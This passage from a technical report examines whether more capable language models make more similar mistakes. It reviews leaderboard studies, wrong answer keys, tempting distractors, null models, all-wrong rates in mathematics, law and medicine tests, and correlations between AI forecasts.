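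The other measure of similarity shows practically no trend on Hugging Face. The separate effects of accuracy are indistinguishable from zero, and only their interaction remains. Kim and colleagues describe the results of their alternative measures as similar, which is true for HELM but overstated here. The product a₁a₂ is positive when both models are above average or both are below, so the interaction mainly shows that models of similar accuracy agree more than models of different accuracy. The rate is 22% when one model is above average and the other below, compared with 26% when both are on the same side. If size and model generation rise with accuracy, as they usually do, the above-average pair has the higher rate, but by less than two percentage points.

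These predictions are approximate. The regressions include only straight-line effects and an interaction, so they can get the shape of the trend wrong. They account for 61% of the variation in error agreement across pairs of models on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

### Ratings of job applicants

The third collection tests the trend on a task without fixed options. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, which gave 1,800 ratings per model. The models came from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers rated 450 of the resume-job pairs themselves and defined a model's error as its rating minus theirs. They measured capability as the correlation between a model's ratings and the human ones, which ranged from 0.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.73 for Amazon's Nova Pro.

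Errors were strongly correlated here as well. The regression predicts a correlation of 0.65 between the errors of two average models from different companies, 0.74 if both are one standard deviation better than average, and 0.65 if both are one standard deviation worse. The correlation therefore rises with capability only among above-average models, as on Hugging Face. Whether a model was its company's latest made no detectable difference.

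The resume-rating result is weaker evidence than the other two because each model's error is its rating minus a human rater's. Suppose the rater gives a resume a 3 when most people would give it a 7. Two models that both answer 7 would each have an error of +4, although neither made a mistake. Any oddity in the human rating therefore appears as an error that the models share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

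### Overlapping pairs and near-copies

Comparing models in pairs produces a lot of data from relatively few models. The 349 Hugging Face models form 60,726 pairs, and each model appears in 348 of them, so one model with unusual errors affects all 348. Kim and colleagues report very small standard errors, mostly 0.001 or less, but they calculate them as if every pair were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, though the estimates may still be right. Goel and colleagues plot one average per model, but those averages aren't independent either, because each model also counts towards the averages of others in its band.

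Tieman and Markou handle this better in a later paper, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compare 38 models, each of which appears in 37 of the 703 pairs. To estimate uncertainty, they randomly resample the models 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result each time. Some samples leave out an unusual model and all its pairs, so the spread of the results reflects how much they depend on that model.

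Many of the Hugging Face models are also near-copies of one another. The leaderboard accepts existing models that users have trained further, as well as merges, which combine the networks of several models without new training. More than 40 of the 349 models have the same architecture and parameter count as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Near-copies tend to have similar accuracy and make similar errors, so they could account for part of the interaction on Hugging Face. The regression controls for shared architecture, but its category for the Qwen2.5-14B architecture includes models from 3 billion to 95 billion parameters, so it cannot isolate the near-copies.

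The study by Goel and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it uses official releases and compares only models from different developers. HELM also has few adapted models, but models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Both models failed about 3,100 questions, or about 22% of the test, and their wrong answers differed on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

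### A snapshot of models up to early 2025

Both studies found the trend by comparing weaker and stronger models in one collection, and neither follows the same developers from one generation to the next. The more accurate models also tend to be larger, newer and more heavily post-trained, and any of these could make their errors similar. Kim and colleagues infer that newer models may be converging, but their most direct evidence is slight. In the Hugging Face regression, being one standard deviation newer in generation is associated with only 0.3 percentage points more error agreement, when accuracy and the other features are equal. A better test of convergence would compare the leading companies' best models from one year with each other, then do the same for the next year's models on the same questions.

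The two studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, also used the same leaderboard, many of the same models and nearly the same MMLU-Pro questions. HELM's questions come from MMLU, the source of many MMLU-Pro questions. A peculiarity of these questions could affect both studies, so the second only partly confirms the first. The main evidence from other material is the resume ratings and Big Bench Hard, where the trend also appeared.

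Nearly all of the models date from 2023 to early 2025. Those on HELM range from Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Hugging Face leaderboard closed in March 2025, and the best model that Kim and colleagues took from it had an accuracy of 73%. Tieman and Markou note that several benchmarks have since become too easy for the strongest models, which leaves few errors to compare.

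Most of these models also answered without writing out their reasoning. In HELM, they were prompted to select an option directly, and the Hugging Face data record how each model ranked the options. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and two models that would give the same immediate answer may give different ones after reasoning.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. A model that would have made a different error in free text has to choose one of the listed wrong options, so it may match another model only because there are few options. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may be more likely to choose them. Error agreement could then rise with accuracy because better models narrow the choice to the same one or two plausible wrong options, even if they have nothing else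 in common.

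## Could the tests themselves produce the trend

Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Both used fixed sets of questions, which can produce that pattern even among models that have nothing in common. Some answer keys contain errors, some incorrect options attract mainly competent models, and some questions are hard for every model. The result also depends on what researchers count as independent errors and on which models they compare.

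### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key lists B but the correct answer is C, two models that both answer C are counted as making the same mistake. Better models are more likely to give the correct answer in such cases. They also make fewer real errors, so wrong keys account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

Wrong answer keys can make measured error agreement rise with accuracy, even when models' real errors are independent. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with four options each, 50 questions have a wrong key. Two models each know the true answer 70% of the time, and their real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. On the 950 questions with a correct key, both models err on 950 × 0.3² = 85.5 and give the same answer on a third of those, or 28.5. On a question with a wrong key, each model picks the listed option 10% of the time,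 so both count as wrong on 50 × 0.9² = 40.5. Their answers match if both give the true answer (0.7² = 0.49) or both pick the same one of the two remaining options (2 × 0.1² = 0.02), which adds 50 × 0.51 = 25.5 matches. Measured error agreement is therefore (28.5 + 25.5) / (85.5 + 40.5), or 43%. For two models with a true accuracy of 95%, the same calculation gives 91%.

| True accuracy of each model | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
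|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 48% | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| Joint failures per 1,000 questions | 272 | 126 | 67 | 51 |
| Apparent shared mistakes per 1,000 questions | 94 | 54 | 44 | 46 |
| Error agreement | 35% | 43% | 65% | 91% |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

If the answer keys were correct, error agreement would be 33% and CAPA would be zero in every column. CAPA's correction for accuracy doesn't help, because it uses accuracy measured with the faulty key.

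Each question with a wrong key can add at most one shared mistake per pair of models, which allows a rough estimate of how much wrong keys contribute to the published trend. In the HELM regressions by Kim and colleagues, error agreement rises from 52% for two below-average models to 60% for two average ones and 74% for two above-average ones. Suppose that 5% of the MMLU questions used there have wrong keys and that models answer them as in the example. Subtracting the joint failures and matches that these questions add leaves about 51%, 58% and 61%, so less than half of the rise remains. If 6% of the keys were wrong, the above-average pair would agree about as often as the below-average pair after the same subtraction.

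Wrong answer keys affect the Hugging Face trend much less. Even the above-average models there answer only about half of the questions correctly, so they often disagree on the questions with wrong keys too. If 5% of the questions had wrong keys, removing them would barely change the rise from 39% to 45%.

### How common wrong keys are

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from one table of right and wrong answers. More capable models match a correct key more often than weaker models do, but they match a wrong key less often. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, assuming first that an arbitrarily capable model would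 always match the key and then that it never would. They flagged the question if the second version fitted better.

This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those that could be fitted. The rate was below 1% for multiple-choice versions of two mathematics sets, 4% for GPQA, and 32% for one part of RM-Bench, where a model picks the better of two responses. As a check, GPT-5.4 was given other models' arguments for and against each answer key. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest.

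Land and Bikel also inspected the 27 items that every text-generating model in their panel missed. According to their notes, 22 had wrong labels and the other five were matters of taste, so none clearly showed all the models sharing a real error. But all 27 come from benchmarks that ask which response is better, and many have unusual faults. In several, the answer labeled better is a one-sentence summary of a recipe or program, not the full version the user asked for. These items are therefore weak evidence about factual tests such as MMLU.

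There is some evidence of errors in the tests behind the capability trend. Land and Bikel traced several faulty items in another benchmark to MMLU-Pro. In one, a hawk drops its prey from 180 metres, and the question asks for the length of the prey's path. The original textbook answer is 209.1 metres. When the makers of MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question, they marked 198.7 as correct and included 209.1 as a wrong option. Land and Bikel also cite earlier work by Gema and colleagues, who found enough wrong answer keys in MMLU to change how models rank. Land and Bikel give no error rate for MMLU-Pro as a whole, and the benchmark in which they found these items isn't a fair sample because it kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

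A model that has memorised a wrong key from a copy of the test will give the listed answer and be marked correct. Land and Bikel found one model that fits this description. Skywork-Reward V2, which scores other models' responses, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Memorisation would make wrong keys contribute less to the trend than the example assumes.

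*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate of suspicious items in MMStar, a test of 1,500 four-option questions with images. On 134 of the questions (8.9%), every readable answer from the three models tested was the same and contradicted the answer key. Human annotators who relabelled MMStar found a rate of the same order. But the paper calls the 134 questions only candidates for review, because the three models also share errors. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after a random shuffle of the questions.

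In both audits, when strong models unanimously contradict the answer key, their answers alone don't show whether the key is wrong or the models share a misconception. Land and Bikel acknowledge this. Their method flagged six GPQA questions on which weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on a plausible distractor. They treated those keys as correct because experts had validated them. GPT-5.4 can't settle such cases either, since it may share the other models' misconception.

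The clearest contrary case is *PHYSICS*, a set of open-ended problems from doctoral qualifying exams that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) later revised with the help of AI agents. Some agents solved each problem without seeing the reference answer, and others compared the two answers and rederived disputed results. The researchers then examined 301 problems that two Qwen models both got wrong according to the key. The models gave the same answer to 168 of them (56%), even though they had no options to choose from. The agents rederived 157 of the matching answers and confirmed only six errors in the key. Nearly all of the matching answers therefore appear to be real shared mistakes, though such mistakes are more likely between two models from the same developer.

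The low number partly reflects how much Zhao and colleagues had already corrected. Their main audit had changed a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems that remain in the dataset, nearly a quarter. They later reviewed the answers that all five leading models missed and removed another 75 problems, 27 of them for a wrong reference answer and 27 for ambiguity. Shared mistakes evidently persist after most of the wrong reference answers are gone, but a match between two strong models is much weaker evidence of one in an unaudited test. The check also covered only one pair of models, so it doesn't show whether matches become more frequent with capability.

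### Distractors that attract better models

Wrong answers also match when one distractor is more tempting than the others. If two models err independently and choose three distractors with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, their error agreement is

q₁² + q₂² + q₃²

When two independent models both get a four-option question wrong, they pick the same wrong option 33% of the time if they choose evenly among the three. If both make 80% of their errors on the same option and 10% on each of the others, they agree 66% of the time. Weak models might choose evenly because they can't tell the wrong options apart, while strong models can usually rule out two of them and make 80% of their errors on the third. Error agreement would then double between the weak pair and the strong pair without any link between the models. Kim and colleagues concede this possibility.

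*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), a set of proverb tests, makes it possible to observe this because it controls how tempting the distractors are. Its questions, written in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, describe an everyday scene and ask which of four proverbs fits it. One distractor shares the theme of the correct proverb. Another is the proverb from the other themes that is closest in meaning by an automatic measure. The third is chosen at random from a different theme. Fourteen open models with up to 35 billion parameters took the tests.

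In Arabic, where the best model reached 70%, the near match drew 34% of the errors and the random proverb 27%. The difference grew with capability. The largest Gemma 3 model chose the near match 16 percentage points more often than the random proverb, while the smallest chose all three distractors about equally. In Amharic, most models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the three kinds of distractor drew almost the same number of errors. Models have to understand a question reasonably well before a plausible wrong answer can mislead them.

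Haj Ahmed and Grissom also measured convergence, the share of wrong answers that fall on a question's most popular distractor. It was 65% in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic. They compare these figures with a chance level of 33%, which is too low, because the most popular of three distractors always gets at least a third of the wrong answers and usually more. The correct chance level depends on how many models miss the question. About six of the fourteen models missed a typical Arabic question, and if six models choose among the distractors at random, the most popular one gets 54% of their answers on average. About four missed a typical Japanese question, which gives 59%, and about ten missed a typical Amharic one, which gives 49%.

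| Language | Models wrong on a typical question | Convergence | Expected if they choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 10 | 53% | 49% |
| Arabic | 6 | 65% | 54% |
| Japanese | 4 | 62% | 59% |

Only the Arabic figure is clearly above chance. Models with little ability in Amharic make nearly random errors, and the Japanese test has only 100 questions and few errors to compare. The results fit the idea that models start to make more of the same mistakes as they become competent, which would also explain the rise among the weakest models in Goel and colleagues' accuracy bands.

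The Arabic results also limit the distractor explanation. If two independent models each split their errors 41%, 34% and 25% among the distractors, they would have the same 16-point gap as the largest Gemma model, but their error agreement would be only 35%. The designed difference between the kinds of distractor is therefore far too small to produce the convergence. Models must be choosing the same wrong answers on particular proverbs for reasons the designers did not control, possibly including a shared misconception.

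Tieman and Markou's baseline addresses part of the problem by estimating each distractor's popularity from other models' errors. But it pools models of all abilities. If good distractors attract more capable models more strongly, the baseline understates how often two strong models would choose the same wrong answer by chance, and some of their apparent excess agreement is due to the distractors.

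Whether the answer options cause the trend makes little practical difference to someone who has models choose from a fixed list, because two models that choose the same wrong option will both mislead the user. It does affect whether the finding carries over to tasks without options. In the resume ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, which had no distractors, similarity rose with capability only among above-average models.

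### Questions that are hard for every model

Uneven difficulty causes extra joint failures, and these can also grow with capability, because weak models make mistakes throughout a test while strong models make them mainly on its hardest questions.

Suppose that 20% of the questions on a four-option test are hard. Two weak models each get 50% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Two strong models each get all of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right. Within each group of questions, the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then about 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.29 for the strong pair, although the models in each pair have nothing in common beyond the difficulty of the questions. Error agreement is 33% for both pairs, because it is calculated only from questions that both models miss.

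Difficulty alone could therefore explain a rise in CAPA or error consistency, which are Goel and colleagues' main evidence, but not the rise in error agreement that Kim and colleagues found. Difficulty would raise error agreement only if the hardest questions also had the most tempting distractors. That is plausible, since a tempting distractor makes a question harder, but it is the same as the distractor explanation.

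Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could account for their trend and concluded that it explains little of it, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the check is only as reliable as its measure of difficulty. A question can be hard because it requires many steps or because every model has learned the same falsehood, and the share of models that miss it doesn't distinguish between the two.

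### What counts as independent

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that this ambiguity affects every estimate of excess agreement. Two of the three have contributed to the research they criticise. Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and Raghavan developed the theory of algorithmic monoculture with Kleinberg. They reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face.

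Their argument centres on the null model, a description of how models would answer if their errors were independent. Researchers count only agreement beyond the null model's predictions as excess. Kim and colleagues' null model assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the distractors, and Goel and colleagues' adds each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues compare both with two versions of item response theory. The fuller version predicts

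probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, taken from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability. The simpler version sets d to zero for every question, so only ability matters.

For each model and question, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then correlate these differences, called residuals, between pairs of models. For the strong pair described above, a null model that ignores question difficulty predicts a 10% chance of failure on every question, so the joint failures on hard questions appear as excess correlation. A null model that includes difficulty predicts a 50% chance of failure on the hard questions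 and none on the easy ones, and the excess disappears.

Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item, so the 14,042 HELM questions become 56,168 items. A model gets a wrong option "right" by not choosing it. If many models choose the same wrong option, that option counts as a difficult item in the null model, which therefore accounts for tempting wrong options as well as difficult questions. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results.

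Nearly all pairs of models look strongly correlated under null models that ignore question difficulty. When the null models include difficulty, the correlations shrink sharply, and some turn slightly negative. Little correlation remains on HELM, but some groups of models on Hugging Face still stand out.

Part of this reduction follows from the method. The fit sets each item's difficulty to match the results of the models under study, so their residuals on that item nearly cancel. The average correlation over all pairs must therefore be close to zero, even if every model has the same misconceptions. The analysis can still detect that some pairs are more alike than others, but it can't measure what all the models have in common.

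A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows the problem. They fitted the null model with difficulty to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their training, and found almost no correlation between them, because the method attributed their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation between the OpenAI models reappeared.

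They repeated this with 57 small classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 40 random forests among them looked independent when analysed alone, but correlated once the analysis also included classifiers built by other methods, and then artificial ones that succeeded or failed at random. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest.

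They also prove that for any pattern of results, however correlated, some null model makes the errors look independent. The proof gives each question its own success probability for every model, and these probabilities can reproduce the results. In practice, this happens gradually. As Jo and colleagues gave each model more separate abilities, up to 64, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero. A null model that explains all the agreement is therefore not evidence that the models are independent.

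This leaves the question open for HELM. Its language models differ almost entirely along a single scale that tracks accuracy, so a null model with one ability per language model and one difficulty per question describes them well. Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the language models are independent, because the collection may not be diverse enough to reveal what they share. On Hugging Face, giving each language model two abilities separates them into two clusters. The clusters roughly match who built the models and what they were built from, rather than accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues regard this as evidence of some real monoculture.

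They do not test whether the excess correlation rises with capability. Their results only cast doubt on how much of the agreement is excess. A flat excess could have looked like a rising one under a null model that ignores question difficulty, as in the CAPA example above. The rise could also be real. If strong models share misconceptions that weak ones lack, fitting question difficulty to both groups would not remove all of the extra correlation among the strong ones.

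### What survives, and what would decide the rest

Better models show more similar errors on these tests, at least up to a middling level of accuracy. This holds under every version of the objections, and anyone who uses such models on similar multiple-choice questions will encounter it whatever the cause. It is less certain that errors keep converging among models that are already competent. The steepest rise, on HELM, is also the one that wrong answer keys could most easily produce. Wrong keys are a less likely explanation for the Hugging Face rise, but that rise is about six percentage points, and wrong options that attract better models could account for it.

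Much of the reanalysis that would settle this can be done with the published answers. A simple first step is to remove suspicious items and repeat the main comparison, as Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. They studied a different question, whether a cheap model can choose an answer from another model's unfinished reasoning, using five benchmarks that include GPQA and MMLU-Pro. After they removed 140 suspicious items, the advantage they had found went from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

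Removing only the questions on which strong models contradict the answer key would distort the capability trend, though, because it would delete real shared mistakes along with the wrong keys. A sounder method is to take a random sample of the questions that models get wrong together at each level of accuracy, and have subject experts answer them without seeing the key or the models' answers. If error agreement no longer rises with accuracy on the questions whose keys the experts confirm, wrong keys explain the trend.

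If it still rises, researchers could estimate each distractor's popularity from models that are about as accurate as the pair but come from other developers. A rise that remains would be strong evidence of convergence, because this baseline already counts any misconception common to capable models as chance. If the rise disappears, the cause could be either tempting distractors or shared misconceptions. Researchers could test the role of difficulty by estimating difficulty from models outside the comparison, then checking whether residual correlations still rise with the accuracy of both models in a pair.

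Answers from people could help distinguish tempting wrong answers from misconceptions specific to language models. If knowledgeable people who miss a question choose the same wrong answer as the strongest models, the wording of the options is probably enough to explain the match. If they choose different wrong answers, the models probably share something that people do not. Asking the models the same questions without options would show how many of the matches depend on the list of answers.

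## Tests of recent models in mathematics, code, law, medicine and forecasting

The leaderboard studies cover models released up to early 2025, and nearly all of their questions are multiple choice. In 2026, researchers tested much newer systems on a wider range of tasks, from competition programming to reading X-rays. Few of these newer studies were designed to test whether shared mistakes grow with capability. Several count how often models fail the same task without checking whether their wrong answers match, so their figures can't be compared with the error agreement measured in the leaderboard studies.

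### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen's study, the largest of these, covers 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open models. Its central measure is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. This rate limits the gain from combining models. A router chooses one model for each question, a vote takes the most common answer, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. All three return an answer that one of the models gave, so they fail whenever every model is wrong. If the all-wrong rate is 5%, none of them can exceed 95% accuracy.

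On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would therefore score 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. The table also covers a harder mathematics set with the same 67 models, programming problems with 18 models, and the multiple-choice form of GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question core of GPQA, with 52 models.

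| Test | Questions | Missed by every model | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

With counts this small, a few faulty questions make a large difference. If six of the 17 MATH-500 problems had wrong answer keys, the rate would drop to 3.3%. Grading errors are also possible. Chen compared final answers by program, and had to regrade everything after finding that an earlier program misread wordy answers. The best score of 83.6% is also surprisingly low, since DeepSeek reported 97.3% on MATH-500 for its R1 model in January 2025. Some correct solutions may still have been marked wrong, and a problem whose answer can take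 several forms could be marked wrong for all 67 models.

The all-wrong rate also depends on the size of the group, because adding a model can lower it but never raise it. The programming rate, from 18 models, is therefore not comparable with the mathematics rate, from 67. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, four models all missed the same 6 of 46 multiple-choice GPQA questions, or 13%, while none of the 130 questions was missed by all 52 of Chen's models.

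Perfect selection is also hard to approach. On an easier mix of tests, it would have added 4.4 percentage points to the accuracy of the best of 15 models, but a router that Chen trained added only about half a point, which could be chance. Groups of three different models of similar accuracy still beat three repeated answers from the best single model, by 2.7 points on average. The different models had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers.

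### Why pairwise correlations don't determine the all-wrong rate

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take a test of four questions, and each misses two. The table lists which models miss each question in two possible cases.

| Question | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both cases, every pair of models fails together on exactly one question in four, as independent models with 50% accuracy would, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all the models fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and on none in the second.

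Predicting the all-wrong rate from pairwise correlations therefore requires an assumption about how larger groups fail. Chen first assumed that a single hidden factor, such as difficulty, links the models' errors and follows a bell curve. With the tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, this assumption predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1% on MATH-500. Giving every pair of models its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The observed rate, 5.2%, is more than twice either prediction. The discrepancy grows with group size. The predicted and observed rates match for two models, but for all 67 the observed rate is about 2.5 times the predicted one.

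Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat every model at once. If a share π of the problems does so, and each of m models errs independently with probability α on the rest, then

all-wrong rate = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

With π = 5% and α = 30%, two models both fail on 13.6% of the problems and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models barely lowers the rate further, because all models fail on the same 5% of problems. Under the bell-curve assumption, the rate would keep falling towards zero.

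This explanation fits the numbers but doesn't identify what is special about those problems. They could be extremely hard, trigger a misconception that all the models have, or have wrong answer keys. Chen recorded only whether each answer was right, so the 67 wrong answers to a problem might all differ. The paper describes the best models as increasingly failing alike on open-ended tasks, but its results show only that current models fail together, because it doesn't compare stronger groups with weaker ones or newer with older.

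### The same questions with and without answer options

Chen gave models the same GPQA questions with and without multiple-choice options. With four options, no question was missed by every model. Without options, 10 of 79 were, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Much of this difference comes from guessing. If 52 models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. Unless one wrong option attracts nearly every model, at least one model will guess the right answer. An all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that models err independently. It also makes a voter or router look more promising than it is, because nobody can tell in advance which model will guess correctly.

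The free-response rate has its own weaknesses. Five language models graded the answers, and they could make the same mistakes as the models they graded. Multiple-choice questions may also have more than one correct answer without the options, like the earlier GPQA question that could be answered in two units.

Answer options can also cause models to fail together. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases, most of them with an X-ray or scan. Six of the clinical scenarios appear twice, once with options and once without. For one patient with a degenerative neck condition, all seven systems passed the open version, but only one passed the version with options.

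Across the six scenarios, the systems passed 12 of 42 attempts without options and 8 of 42 with them. Sixteen verdicts changed with the format, ten in favour of the open version and six in favour of the version with options, a split that chance could easily produce. The changes are partly due to grading, because a system can pass an open question by describing every reasonable treatment but must choose one from a list of options. In one scenario, the options led systems to notice an injury they had missed in the open version.

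### Matching wrong answers in medicine and law

On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases in ClinEdge, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second company's system does not really provide a second opinion.

Sharma and colleagues chose the cases in a way that makes such matches more likely. Each case had to have a feature that the clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily overlooked second fracture or a patient history that conflicts with the scan. Several of the wrong options were answers that the systems had already given to open questions. The result applies to cases designed to mislead these systems, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the failure rates as everyday error rates. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether they would choose the same wrong options.

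A majority is also a weak criterion. If all seven systems miss a four-option case and choose among the three distractors at random, at least four will choose the same one 52% of the time. If the case has only two distractors, a majority is certain. At least five systems chose the same wrong option on 7 of the 11 cases, which is a stronger result. Even if all seven systems missed a case, random choice among three distractors would produce that much agreement only 14% of the time.

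Across the whole set, the systems also failed together more often than chance predicts, though not dramatically so. All seven failed 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six expected from their individual failure rates. Pairs of systems had the same pass-or-fail result on 74.4% of cases, against 66.8% for independent systems. This gives an error consistency of 0.23, lower than the 0.375 for the pair in the earlier worked example. The systems' pass rates, between 16% and 25%, are too close together to show any trend with capability.

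*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 four-option questions, written mostly by law students and lawyers and reviewed by experts. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues don't define this percentage precisely. If it is the share of wrong answers that went to each question's most popular wrong option, like convergence in the proverb tests, it has a higher chance level than error agreement. It would also include questions that only one model missed, for which the share is automatically 100%. Strong convergence is still the most likely interpretation, because questions missed by at least one model were missed by more than five on average, and random choices by that many models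 would be much more spread out.

Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and most of those look unfair. One depends on a resolution the models were never given, another is ambiguous, and a third concerns a point that legal scholars dispute. On the remaining two, the correct answer was an option such as "both" or "none", and the models preferred a specific one.

A majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model but well above the models' average of 75%. If 15 models with that average accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between 84.3% and 98% reflects everything that makes the models fail together, including some questions being harder than others, so shared misconceptions can't explain all of it.

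Two smaller studies measure shared mistakes more directly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compares matching wrong answers between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models with a baseline that shuffles the wrong answers but keeps each model's preference for particular options. This keeps a shared habit, such as favouring option C, from being mistaken for a shared misconception. The results suggest that the models share some errors, but one comparison rests on only 12 shared wrong answers and is not statistically significant. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions (5.7%). Since each question allows only two answers, models that all get it wrong must give the same answer, so this count can't distinguish shared mistakes from joint failures.

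### Forecasts of the same event

Error correlations are harder to interpret when nobody could have known the right answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The events had already been resolved, and the models, though not the study, are about two years old. Spiro defined a model's error as

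error = forecast − outcome

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

The definition makes a high correlation almost inevitable, because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose each event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome varies between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, and this variation enters both forecasters' errors. The variance of each forecaster's own noise is only 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore

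0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

These forecasters share no misjudgment. If each forecast were perfect, at exactly 50%, the correlation would be 1. Adding independent noise of 27 points to each forecast would make both forecasters worse but lower the correlation to 0.77, the figure Spiro found. Odd human ratings cause a similar problem in the resume study by Kim and colleagues.

Metaculus users' forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 comes from unpredictable outcomes. The average squared error was 0.084 for the users' combined forecast and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the models. If the combined forecast gave the correct probabilities, the unpredictable part of the outcomes would have a variance of 0.084. The models' errors have a variance of about 0.16 once their average bias is removed. Even if the models departed from the users' forecast independently of one another, their errors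 would then correlate at about 0.084 / 0.16, or 0.5.

The models' departures from the human forecast are therefore probably similar, but much less similar than 0.77 implies. Some of that similarity may arise because the models received only the question and some background, whereas Metaculus users could follow the news while a question was open. A clearer sign of shared judgment is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not capture this shared bias, because it measures only how errors vary around their average.

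### Evidence that stronger models are less alike

Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by how often they chose the same answer. The four strongest, from four different developers, formed a tight cluster, while the two weakest stood apart. This pattern could reflect higher accuracy rather than a growth in shared mistakes, because raw agreement rises with accuracy even between independent models. If they were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would agree about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for Command R and Nova Lite, the two weakest.

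The car-wash question from the beginning of this report led to a study with the opposite result. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers and practical details. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the request. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and MiniMax M2.7 only 8.8%. Failures overlapped most among weaker models and least between Claude Opus 4.7 and other models.

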